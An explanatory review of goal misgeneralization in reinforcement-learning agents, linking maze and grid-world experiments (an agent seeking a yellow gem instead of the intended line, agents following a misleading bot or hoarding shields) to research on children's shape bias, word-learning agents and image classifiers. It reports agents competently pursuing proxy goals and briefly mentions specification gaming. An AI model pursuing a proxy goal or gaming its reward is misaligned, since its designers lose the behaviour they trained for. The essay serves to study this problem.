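# How Perceptual Biases Affect Which Goal a Trained Agent Learns

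## What it means for an agent to learn a goal from a visual cue

An agent trained by reward to reach an object has to recognize it by some visible property, such as its color, its shape or its place on the screen. Often several properties would work equally well, and the training does not determine which one the agent relies on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find its way through mazes to a yellow diagonal line, which was the only source of reward and appeared at a new spot in every maze. Then they put the agent in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line instead. An agent that had learned to seek yellow things should go to the gem, while one that had learned to seek lines should go to the red line. The training reward favored neither, but the agent usually went to the gem.

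A cue is any property of the input that a learner can use to decide what to do. In the training mazes, the cues "yellow" and "line-shaped" always appeared together, so an agent could collect every reward by following one and ignoring the other. Psychologists encountered the same ambiguity much earlier in children, who tend to extend a newly learned word to things of the same shape. Computer scientists have since used the psychologists' tests on networks that recognize images. If those results carried over to agents, a designer could predict which cue a maze agent or a robot will follow, and could perhaps change it by altering the training images.

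### The agent and its input

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, the environment returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In the maze, the agent received 10 points for reaching the line and nothing for anything else. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes an observation and returns an action (here a step up, down, left or right). The policy runs without the reward at test time, so a gem-seeking agent will keep collecting gems whether or not they earn anything.

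The policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, and its observation is a small picture. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) rebuilt the maze experiment in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their picture consists of three 64-by-64 grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has no grid of its own, so a pure yellow pixel has 255 in the red and green grids and 0 in the blue. A convolutional network passes small filters over these grids. Filters in the first layer respond to local patterns such as an edge or a patch of one color, later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, and the final layers turn the result into a choice of move. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention and then test the argument that color might be the easier cue because it is almost directly present in the raw numbers, while a shape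 is a relation among many pixels.

Finding out which cue the agent follows requires an out-of-distribution test, meaning one whose inputs differ from the training data in a way that matters for behavior. Replacing the yellow line with a gem and a red line is such a change. New mazes from the same generator would not reveal which cue the agent follows, because they all contain a yellow line.

### Goal misgeneralization

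Agents can fail in new conditions in several ways. Langosco and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralization for the case where an agent stays competent but pursues something other than what its designers meant the training reward to teach. Their formal version compares two explanations of the agent's path through the test environment, written τ:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

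Here *R* runs over possible rewards, and *d* runs over "devices", fixed rules that map an observation to a move without optimizing anything. The weights η are the prior plausibilities of each reward or device, before anyone has seen the path. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average over its test paths, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)>p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$, meaning that pursuit of some other reward explains its behavior better than an unoptimized rule does.

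Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on rule-generated paths in a 20-by-20 grid, and it classified these clear-cut cases correctly. Paths that ran straight to the goal's former square had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means more probable), giving a 0.9999 probability of "agent". For paths that moved at random unless they came across a memorized route, that probability fell to about 0.07. The calculations quickly become intractable in large environments, and for the maze and their other games the researchers watched where the agent went and proposed a goal that fitted.

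The word "low" has no set threshold. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, suggest comparing an agent's performance with what would have happened without an agent. By that standard, the gem-seeking agent earns no reward but does no damage.

An agent that has lost its capability fails differently from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot competently around the obstacles while its reward became increasingly negative. Only the second failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Shah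 and colleagues also require, unlike Langosco and colleagues, that the agent be capable of the intended task in the test setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little extra tuning would bring out the behavior. This condition matters for visual cues because if the network cannot distinguish a red line from the maze floor, its going to the yellow gem is no evidence that it ranks color above shape.

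In goal misgeneralization, the agent scores poorly on a reward that was correct throughout training. This differs from what Shah and colleagues call specification gaming, in which a badly written reward lets an agent score highly by doing something undesirable. "Reach the yellow line" was the right objective in every training maze, so checking it more carefully would have changed nothing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for systems that answer questions: no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect.

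Langosco and colleagues note that the maze case counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, and that the same agent would be a success if the designer wanted yellow things. Which cue the agent follows is a factual question that doesn't depend on what the designer wanted.

### When it happens, and inductive bias

Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new settings. Otherwise, the agent tends to memorize sequences of moves and fails when the setting changes. Second, there must be a proxy goal that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere. In the platform game CoinRun, "go right" was such a proxy because the coin was always at the right-hand end during training.

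An agent can learn to pursue a proxy even if the proxy does not perfectly match the true goal in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world with apples, which earned a point each, monsters, which took away a point on contact, and shields, which protected against monsters but earned nothing. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of each episode. In 200-step tests, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) similarly proves that if situations that separate the proxy from the true goal are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the proxy can come close to the best achievable average reward.

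Both conditions are easy to meet, but meeting them does not guarantee that an agent will learn the proxy. According to Langosco and colleagues, the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit the training data. They expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they use cues that are simpler or better suited to the model's biases, or because they provide reward more often along the way. This is a conjecture. The experiments show agents following proxies, but the researchers leave for future work the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

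The 2022 forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* gives a reason to expect agents to learn simpler goals. A goal that takes fewer of the network's weights to encode leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one of them. The post includes no experiments. Its argument also can't be used to predict which goal an agent will learn in the maze until someone shows whether "yellow" or "line" takes fewer weights to encode in a convolutional network.

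Chance can also affect which goal an agent learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Repeated runs of such a pipeline can produce models that generalize differently. D'Amour and colleagues retrained image, medical and language models while changing only arbitrary choices such as the seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, including its starting weights. The models performed equally well on ordinary tests but differed on tests designed to probe particular behaviors. This suggests that training agents with different seeds can help show whether a setup strongly favors one goal. If a hundred maze agents with different seeds all go to the gem, something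 in the setup favors that behavior. If they split between goals, one agent's result is a poor guide to what another will learn.

### What counts as a goal

For experiments like these, an agent's goal can be defined as what it reliably steers toward when cues conflict, without assuming that the agent has wishes. Shah and colleagues also define goals by behavior, and they don't require the model to contain a representation of a goal. Animal researchers have long used similar behavioral tests. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes one in which experimenters move the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops going to the old location, they take this as evidence that it had a goal rather than just a habit.

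The behavioral definition doesn't settle how specifically to describe a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. Its goal might be this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and each new test rules out some descriptions while leaving others. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The maze agent raises the same problem. A pure red pixel and a pure yellow pixel have the same value in the red grid and differ only in the green grid, so "goes to yellow" might really be "goes to whatever is bright in the green grid", and only a test with more colors would distinguish the two. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion seems stronger than a designer needs, though, because a designer can find out whether a robot will pick up the gem or the line without settling on the most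 precise description of its goal.

Behavior can also be misleading about an agent's goal, because an agent with a wrong internal picture of its surroundings may miss its target while acting sensibly on that picture. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a map of a grid world from a language model's internal activity and evaluates the model's moves against that map.

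### The cue-conflict test and the shape-bias score

In a cue-conflict test, cues that agreed in training point to different answers, so the system's choice shows which cue it uses. The mazes with a gem and a red line are one example, and the best-known example comes from image recognition. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues blended pictures so that an image had, for instance, the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, then asked people and networks to name the object. The researchers made 1,280 such images across 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

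Researchers summarize the outcome as a shape-bias score:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape choices}}{\text{shape choices}+\text{rival-cue choices}}$$

Suppose a network labels 100 blended images and gives the shape's category 30 times, the texture's category 60 times and something else 10 times. The score excludes the 10 other answers, so it is 30/(30+60), or about 0.33.

The score counts only answers that match the shape or the texture, so it doesn't show how often a network recognizes either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same 0.8 as a network with 80% and 20%, although the first hardly recognizes either cue. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. For convolutional networks on Geirhos and colleagues' images, Kim and colleagues report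 average accuracies of 4% for shape and 21% for texture when every label is allowed, and 20% and 30% when the labels are restricted to a preselected set. Scores calculated from those averages are 0.16 with every label and 0.40 with the restricted set, for the same networks and images.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a network may follow one cue over another because that cue is more conspicuous, even if the network doesn't depend on it in ordinary images. In the blended pictures, the borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object, and it brings color and bits of outline with it. When the researchers suppressed one cue at a time, a standard network kept 80% of its accuracy with texture smoothed away but only 28% with local shape scrambled. This is strong evidence against using the test to measure what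 a classifier relies on. The objection is weaker for an agent's goal, because there the question is what the agent does with two candidates in view. A researcher still needs to make the two objects about equally visible before attributing the result to color or shape itself.

A shape-bias score is also hard to interpret without knowing which cue shape was tested against. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested shape against color by having a network match, for example, a silver tuning fork to either a black tuning fork or a silver guitar capo. An Inception network, trained on the large ImageNet collection of labeled photographs, matched by shape 68% of the time on one set of pictures and 97% on another. Geirhos and colleagues tested shape against texture on GoogLeNet, a network of the same family, and only 31.2% of its shape-or-texture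 answers went to shape, compared with 95.9% for people. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because one study had networks match objects and the other had them name objects. Still, a network could consistently favor texture over shape and shape over color. The maze agent had to choose between shape and color, so Ritter and colleagues' result, taken at face value, suggests that it would go to the red line, but it usually did not.

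### What could settle the choice

A case like this has several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. Networks of a given kind may have a fixed perceptual preference, like children's preference for shape. If so, they should favor the same cue across tasks and seeds, whatever the particular colors and shapes.

Alternatively, the training data may determine which cue the agent learns. If so, the agent should learn the cue with the higher predictivity, meaning the one that more reliably indicates the right answer in training, and changing the data should change which cue it learns. Predictivity cannot explain which cue the agent learned in the yellow-line mazes, because both cues were perfectly predictive.

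*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity from its availability, which is how easily a given network can extract the cue from raw input. In the experiments, networks sometimes relied on a highly available cue even when another was more predictive, and making an object larger in the picture increased a network's reliance on it. If availability determines what the maze agent learns to seek, then enlarging the line or changing its contrast with the background should change that goal.

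If chance determines which goal an agent learns, agents that differ only in their random seed should learn different goals. Brown and Young (2026) suggest that training history also has an influence. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained maze agents on one goal and then on another, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Two agents with identical final training could therefore pursue different objects because their earlier training differed.

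More than one of these can be true at once, and when a preference is weak, the seed can still strongly affect which goal the agent learns. Fixed preference and availability are the hardest to tell apart, because a network that always finds color easy to extract looks like one with a built-in preference for color. To separate them, an experimenter has to change how easy a cue is to extract while keeping the choice between color and shape the same, for instance by repeating the test with a line and a gem whose colors fall in different grids.

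## Children and an artificial agent learning what a new word refers to

Research on children strongly influenced the idea that a learner might favor one cue regardless of the task. When an adult holds up a red plastic cup and says "cup", a child could take the word to mean cups, red things, plastic things or that particular object. A single example does not rule out any of these, just as the training mazes did not separate "yellow" from "line-shaped". Yet by about age two, children who learn a new name for a solid object usually apply it to other things of the same shape.

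### The dax experiment

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones demonstrated this in *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988). They showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults a roughly U-shaped wooden object, about 5 centimeters wide, and called it a "dax". Both the object and the word were new, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about either. The experimenters then showed them other objects that each differed from the dax in one respect. Some were wooden U's 1.25 or 4 times as wide, some were U's of the original size made of sponge or covered in cloth, and others were wooden and the same size but had a different shape.

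In some trials the experimenter held up one object and asked whether it was a dax. In others the child had to choose between two objects. A choice between a much larger U and an object of the original size but a different shape, for instance, is a cue-conflict test. Children and adults tended to extend the word to objects that differed from the dax in size or texture, but not in shape, as van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012) recount in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*. Landau and colleagues also asked some children which object "goes with" the first one, without naming it. These children did not favor shape in the same way, so children can't be extending the word by shape just because they notice shape first.

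The original experiment was small, and Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, including Smith, concede in their review *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation* that its sample and statistical tests would not meet today's standards. They also show that children's answers depend heavily on how the experimenter asks the question. When objects can change shape, children who must choose between two go by shape, but children who judge one object at a time accept a match in either shape or material. A forced choice can therefore make a mild preference look like a firm rule. This applies to the maze agent too, since it had to choose between a gem and a red line.

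### How learning names could train attention

One explanation of the bias, called the attentional-learning account, is that children learn it from the words they already know. Many early English nouns, such as "ball", "cup" and "chair", each name solid things of similar shape, so a child who has learned enough of them may start to attend to shape whenever someone names an object. If this account is right, teaching a child more nouns of this kind should make the bias appear earlier.

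In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned half of sixteen 17-month-olds to training. Once a week for seven weeks, each trained child played with four pairs of invented objects, five minutes per pair. The two objects in a pair had the same name ("wif", "zup", "dax" or "lug") and the same shape, but differed in everything else. The experimenter said the name at least ten times for each object. Halfway through, the experimenter brought out a third object that matched one of the pair in color and the other in texture, but had a different shape. The experimenter told the child, for example, that it was not a wif, and put it away.

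In week eight, the experimenter held up one of the familiar objects, named it and asked for another. The child could choose among three new objects, one matching in shape, one in color and one in texture, so a child who guessed would choose the shape match 33% of the time. Trained children chose it 88% of the time and untrained children 36%. In week nine, the experimenter used new names for new objects, and trained children still chose the shape match 70% of the time, compared with 34% for untrained children. This suggests that the trained children had learned more than what wifs and zups look like.

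By their parents' count, trained children also began to say an average of 41.4 new object names over eight weeks, compared with 13.8 for untrained children. The groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether parents who came to the laboratory every week might have started teaching more words at home. All 24 children attended six weekly training sessions. Eight received the original training. Another eight played with the same objects, but the experimenter never named the objects. The remaining eight heard names for four pairs of objects, two matched by color and two by texture. When tested with new names and new objects, the children with the original training chose by shape 65% of the time. Those who had heard no names did so 32% of the time, and those trained on the color and texture pairs did so 34% of the time,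 about what guessing would give. Only the original training sped up the learning of object names outside the laboratory.

The children who heard no names during training still noticed that the training objects went together by shape. When the experimenter named those objects in the test, the children extended the names by shape 62% of the time, but they did not do the same with unfamiliar objects. Playing with same-shaped objects therefore taught them only about those objects, and children needed to hear names during training to learn how names apply to new objects.

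The groups were small, and the parents who counted the words also attended the sessions. But the children were assigned to groups at random, and the main result was found twice. It also fits much other evidence, reviewed by Kucker and colleagues, that the preference for shape is not fixed. The size of a child's vocabulary predicts the shape bias better than age does. Children who know many names for solid things that are grouped by material, such as "chalk" and "ice", are more likely to extend new names by material. Sixteen-month-olds in a highchair, where they usually encounter applesauce and other soft foods, also extend names by material more often than children of the same age at an ordinary table.

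### Inferring a rule about names from four categories

Smith and colleagues describe how a child could learn a general rule from only four categories. The child first attaches "ball" to particular balls, then notices that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped, and finally notices that, across names, things with the same name have the same shape. This rule lets the child extend a name after a single example.

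Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this kind of inference into a probability model in *Learning Overhypotheses with Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2007). An overhypothesis is a belief about what categories are like in general, as opposed to a belief about one category. In a simple version of the model, each property, such as shape or color, has a number α that expresses how mixed categories tend to be in that property. If the property has *K* equally common values, a second object with a given name matches the first with probability

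$$P(\text{match})=\frac{1+\alpha/K}{1+\alpha}$$

When α for a property is close to 0, things with the same name nearly always match on that property. When α is large, they match only at the chance rate of 1/*K*. The learner does not know α and has to estimate it separately for each property from the names it has learned.

One example is a learner that distinguishes ten shapes and ten colors and, for each feature, considers only α = 0.1 and α = 10, which it initially finds equally likely. Two objects with the same name then match on a feature with probability 0.92 if α = 0.1 and 0.18 if α = 10. Each pair that matches in shape therefore favors the low value for shape by about 5 to 1, and four such pairs favor it by about 650 to 1. If the colors differ in all four pairs, each mismatch favors the high value for color by 10 to 1, and all four favor it by 10,000 to 1. After eight objects and four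 names, the learner is almost certain that names depend on shape and not on color, and it will apply that to a ninth object it has never seen.

The calculation has no built-in bias toward shape. Given four pairs that matched in color, the same learner would have concluded that objects are named by color. Given two pairs that matched in color and two that matched in texture, as in Smith and colleagues' mixed training, color and texture would tie.

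### Shape as a sign of what a thing is

Paul Bloom and Gil Diesendruck instead argue that children understand a name as referring to a kind of thing, and go by shape because it is usually a good sign of kind. Objects that people make for the same purpose tend to have similar shapes, as do animals with the same biological structure. If they are right, children should rely on shape whenever they think about kinds, even when no one mentions a name. They should also stop relying on shape when they have better evidence of what a thing is.

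Diesendruck and Bloom (2003) tested the first prediction in *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?* They showed 48 Israeli three-year-olds four invented objects. For each object, the child chose among three others, one matching it in shape, one in color and one in material. One group heard a new name for the object and looked for another with that name. A second group looked for one "of the same kind", and a third for one that "goes with" the first. Over the four trials, children chose the shape match an average of 3.1 times for names, 3.2 times for kinds and 1.9 times for "goes with". Guessing would give 1.33. Two-year-olds, with an average age of two years and eight months, chose it 2.9, 3.1 and 1.4 times.

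In another study, Diesendruck and Bloom avoided the word "kind" and told 32 three-year-olds a fact about each object. Some facts would plausibly hold for a whole type of product, such as that the object came from a certain factory. When asked which other object came from there, children chose the shape match an average of 2.7 times out of four. They chose it 2.0 times when the fact concerned one object's history, such as that it was a present from the experimenter's uncle. This difference was predicted, but 2.0 is still above chance, and Diesendruck and Bloom call their own explanation of that result ad hoc.

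The evidence on whether other information can override shape is mixed. Diesendruck and Bloom cite some experiments in which children named objects by shape and ignored a shared function, such as wiping up water, and others in which children named objects by a shared function, such as painting four parallel lines. Bloom explains the difference by arguing that many things can wipe up water, but a tool that paints four parallel lines must have been designed to do so. This explanation is plausible, although Bloom proposed it after the results were known.

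Diesendruck and Bloom have good evidence that the shape bias extends beyond naming by age two and a half. They acknowledge that they have much less evidence about where it comes from. The children Smith and colleagues tested were more than a year younger, and at that age shape guided only those whom the experimenters had trained with names. Children may first learn to attend to shape by learning names, then use what they have learned to reason about kinds when they are older. Diesendruck and Bloom mention a version of this possibility, and their experiments can't exclude it.

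### Other languages and other kinds of object

*Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a preregistered meta-analysis of 71 studies, finds a robust shape bias overall. But this literature is mostly about English-speaking children, as an earlier version of the analysis points out, so the average is a poor guide to how much the bias varies between languages.

Individual comparisons suggest that the properties children use to extend a new name vary with the language they are learning. Kucker and colleagues describe experiments with objects that have eyes, shoes or other hints that they might be animals. English-learning two-year-olds extend the names of such objects by shape alone. Japanese-learning two-year-olds require both shape and texture to match, and English-learning children do the same by three. Japanese has different verbs for the presence of living and non-living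 things (*iru* and *aru*), which could draw children's attention to the distinction earlier. In one experiment, the only hint was four short pipe cleaners that could pass for limbs. Japanese-speaking children, who also heard the corresponding verb, treated the objects as animals and required both properties to match, while English-speaking children went by shape. For substances without a stable form, English-speaking children go by material when the name is used as a mass noun, as in "some dax" instead of "a dax".

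The objects around a child may matter as much as the language. In *The origins of the shape bias*, Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues compared English speakers in the United States with Tsimane' speakers in the Bolivian Amazon. American children and adults were more likely than the Tsimane' to extend a new name by shape instead of material or color. The Tsimane' systematically avoided objects that had nothing in common with the named one, so they had understood the task. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that exposure to manufactured objects, and to talk about them, strengthens the bias. The American result is somewhat fragile. FORRT's atlas of replications lists a single attempt, with a mixed outcome, in which US adults went by shape overall but the result depended on which object they saw first as the example.

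### An agent that learns words in a room

Researchers can easily teach an artificial agent color words alone, which nobody can do with a child. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), then at DeepMind, did this in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*. Their agent starts at one end of a simulated 3D room with two rotating objects at the other end. At every step it receives a single word and an 84-by-84 picture of what is in front of it, in red, green and blue grids like those of the maze agent. It can make eight kinds of movement, such as stepping forward or turning to look left, and usually needs about 60 movements to reach an object. The agent gains 10 points for bumping into the object that fits the word and loses 10 for bumping into the other. If it reaches neither within 100 steps, it gets nothing.

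A convolutional network processes the picture, and a lookup table converts the word into a list of numbers. Another layer combines the two and passes the result to a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. The agent computes its next movement from that memory. It starts with random weights, so it has to learn to see and walk while it learns what the words mean.

Most words were unambiguous. The target for a shape word could have any of the training colors, so only shape helped the agent find it. For color words, only color helped. But Hill and colleagues also taught the agent some deliberately ambiguous words. They always paired "dax", for example, with a black pencil, and the agent never saw any other pencil or anything else black, so it could earn every reward for "dax" by looking for either pencils or black things.

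To find out whether the agent had linked the word to shape or color, the experimenters periodically paused training and gave it the word "dax" with, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork. Blue things and forks had not appeared in training, so each object combined one familiar property with one new one. A choice by shape counted as +10 and a choice by color as −10, and the researchers averaged the score over 1,000 test episodes. An agent that chose by shape three times out of four would score +5, and one with no preference about 0.

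Hill and colleagues compared agents trained on three vocabularies. An agent that learned eight color words and no shape words took the new word "dax" to refer to color. An agent that learned eight shape words and eight color words did too. Only an agent that learned twenty shape words and no color words showed a notable preference for shape over color.

The dax was the same black pencil and earned the same reward in all three cases, so the other words alone changed what the agent took "dax" to mean, much as four invented names changed how toddlers understood a fifth. This supports the attentional-learning account in one limited respect, by showing that a learner can acquire a bias toward shape over color without the understanding that Bloom and Diesendruck attribute to children. The agent has no knowledge of what pencils are for and no concept of kinds beyond what its rewards taught it. The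 result does not show that children acquire the bias this way, and Hill and colleagues say they are not offering the agent as an accurate model of human word learning.

The balanced vocabulary is the most interesting case for predicting goals because its words don't favor either cue. An ideal learner of the kind Kemp and colleagues describe would be roughly undecided. The toddlers in Smith and colleagues' study chose at chance after hearing two names based on color and two based on texture. The agent chose by color, so something other than its vocabulary must have favored color.

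Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent favors color because of its input. It gets color, but not shape, directly from the pixel values, so learning to use color may be the faster way to more reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later tested a similar argument. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, color would be the more available cue. The room may add to this advantage because the objects rotate, so a pencil's outline changes from one frame to the next while its color stays much the same. Children, by contrast, can pick things up and turn them over, which Kucker and colleagues think may teach them about three-dimensional shape. *To Touch or Not to Touch*, by Lorenz and Kucker, also lists the chance to explore objects among the things that attention to shape depends on.

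A second experiment gives the availability explanation some support. Hill and colleagues built a version of the agent that could weight the output of each of its three visual layers according to the word it received. The agent relied more on the early layers for color words and comparatively more on the later layers for shape words, as expected if color takes less computation to extract. But the researchers did not vary how easy the colors or shapes were to see, so a built-in preference for color in this architecture would explain the result equally well.

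Hill and colleagues' other explanation is the mix of words the agent learns. They use it to account for the opposite finding of Ritter and colleagues, whose ImageNet-trained networks preferred shape to color. Far more ImageNet categories depend on shape than on color, so learning them resembles learning the twenty-shape-word vocabulary on a much larger scale. This would reconcile the two results, but it remains a hypothesis because Hill and colleagues did not train an image network on a balanced set of labels.

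The experiment has gaps. Eight color words were enough for a color bias and twenty shape words for a shape bias, but shape doesn't necessarily need more than twice as much training. The researchers report no agent trained on eight shape words alone, and none trained on twenty shape words and a few color words, so the effect of the number of shape words is hard to separate from the effect of having no color words. They also trained 16 copies of each agent with different settings and reported the five that performed best. In the balanced condition, a copy that happened to learn the color words early might be more likely to end up among those five, which could exaggerate the color bias. Readers can't tell from the published averages how the other 11 copies behaved or whether the best five agreed with one another. All the agents had the same basic architecture.

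### From names to goals

For this agent, understanding a word and having a goal are the same thing. The word identifies which object gives a reward, and the agent can show how it interprets "dax" only by walking up to an object. A bias in how it interprets names is therefore also a bias in which goal it pursues, and the test with the blue pencil and the black fork has the same structure as the maze with the red line and the yellow gem.

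A child can believe that all U-shaped things are daxes without wanting one. Diesendruck and Bloom tested whether children prefer objects that match in shape, as a check on their materials. They showed 16 three-year-olds and 16 two-year-olds the same objects as before, but told them to choose one instead of asking about names or kinds. The three-year-olds picked the shape match 1.4 times out of four and the two-year-olds 1.3 times, which is chance. So children who would almost certainly have named these objects by shape did not choose them by shape. Nobody had rewarded them for finding the first object, and they might have chosen differently after a few hundred rewards. But the naming results alone give little reason to think that a child, let alone a network, would pursue goals by shape.

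A dog trained with rewards is closer to the agent's situation than a child is. Van der Zee and colleagues tested Gable, a border collie who reliably knew 43 words, learned as commands to fetch and rewarded with praise or play. After ten minutes with a furry, light blue object called a "dax", Gable heard the word and could choose which of several other objects to fetch. In all ten trials with one object of the dax's size and one larger object, Gable brought the one that matched in size, and shape made no detectable difference. The larger objects might just have been awkward to carry, so the researchers repeated the test with a medium-sized standard object and both smaller and larger alternatives. Gable again chose the matching size in 13 of 18 trials, although by then the dog had also begun to favor whatever lay on the right. After 39 days with the dax, Gable tended to choose by texture instead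 of size.

The study tested only one dog, and its second result is statistically marginal. Still, it shows that learning dozens of object names doesn't have to produce a human-like preference for shape. *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, an article from Scientific American, notes that Gable handled everything by mouth, where size and texture are easy to feel. If this explains Gable's choices, the dog, like Hill and colleagues' agent, relied on a property that its own senses could easily detect.

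The maze agent receives no words. Its yellow line is like a single ambiguous word, because the agent has no other targets from which to learn whether goals are defined by shape or by color. Hill and colleagues did not report a case like this. The closest is their balanced vocabulary, with which their agent chose by color, as the maze agent usually did. Both accounts of children's shape bias also suggest that the maze agent should not share it, since the agent has no stock of shape-based names and no notion of what lines and gems are for. If the mix of other targets matters as much in a maze as it did in the room, a designer who wants the agent to seek lines could reward it in other episodes for finding things of a given shape in many different colors. Twenty such targets were enough to make Hill and colleagues' agent choose by shape, though it had no color words to learn at the same time.

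## Which cue image networks use when several are equally informative

Hill and colleagues' agent had to learn to see, walk and understand words all at once, so several things could explain why it chose color. An image classifier only has to label pictures, and researchers can control every cue in its training pictures. Several groups ran experiments with image classifiers between 2018 and 2023. When color and shape predicted the label equally well, networks relied on color. In other experiments, networks preferred shape to color. Differences in what the training labels depended on explain this apparent contradiction.

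### Four cues and one label

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, adapted a clinical test of how flexibly people switch between rules for sorting cards. Their pictures were 64 by 64 pixels and showed one simple object on a black background. The object's color, shape, scale and orientation each took three values, and in the training pictures all four changed together with the picture's label, of which there were also three. Label 1 might always go with small red squares at one angle, and label 2 with larger green ellipses at another. The object's position varied at random and did not predict the label. A network could therefore reach perfect accuracy by using any one of the four cues.

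The test pictures contained all 81 combinations of the four cues. Suppose a test object has the scale paired with label 1 in training, the shape paired with label 2 and the color paired with label 3. If the network outputs label 3, it is probably using color. For each cue, the researchers calculated how often the network's output matched the label paired with that cue in training, weighting all 81 combinations equally.

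A network that relies entirely on color scores exactly one third on every other cue. It answers "1" for all 27 combinations that have the first color. Each of the three shapes appears in 9 of those, so the network's answer matches the shape 9 times out of 27. The same is true of the other two colors, and of scale and orientation. A shape score of 33% therefore doesn't show that a network can't recognize shapes.

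Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network with ten seeds each: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20), and a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and compares them. All three scored near 100% on color. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on everything else. ResNet20 relied on color slightly less exclusively, making some use of scale, then shape, then orientation. The results varied little between seeds. The preference for color can't be specific to convolution, since two of the three networks have no convolutional filters. But all three received images in which a single pixel of the object is enough to identify its color.

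When the researchers left color out of the set of informative cues, networks relied on scale instead, and the order of the remaining cues stayed the same. The researchers also tried photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. Networks tended to use ethnicity most, then gender, then age, but the three together did not account for the networks' accuracy, so the networks must also have been using something the researchers had not labeled. Any cue-conflict test can miss such a cue, because it only compares the cues that the experimenter thought to vary.

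An earlier experiment without color produced an equally lopsided result. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, trained a network on small black-and-white images that each carried two cues. One was where scattered pixels tended to fall (everywhere, near the center or in a corner), and the other was a combination of three symbols, such as two crosses and a plus sign. Each cue used 27 pixels. The trained network classified 96% of images correctly from the scattered pixels alone and 33% from the symbols alone, which is chance. The same kind of network reached 100% when trained on the symbols alone, but this took an average of 849 passes through the training data, compared with 95 for the scattered pixels. The researchers suggest that the network learns whichever solution it can reach sooner.

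### Are there more ways to use a simple cue?

Scimeca and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how many solutions use each cue. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training pictures perfectly, and some of them use color while others use orientation. If the color-using settings fill much more of the space of possible weights, training is more likely to end at one of them.

The argument for why they should fill more of it comes from earlier work on randomly chosen weights. The probability that such weights compute a function *f* obeys roughly

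$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where *a* > 0 and *b* are constants and *K*(*f*) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate this length in general. As a substitute, Scimeca and colleagues trained versions of ResNet20 of different widths and recorded how many weights a network needed to learn each cue with less than 1% error on the training data.

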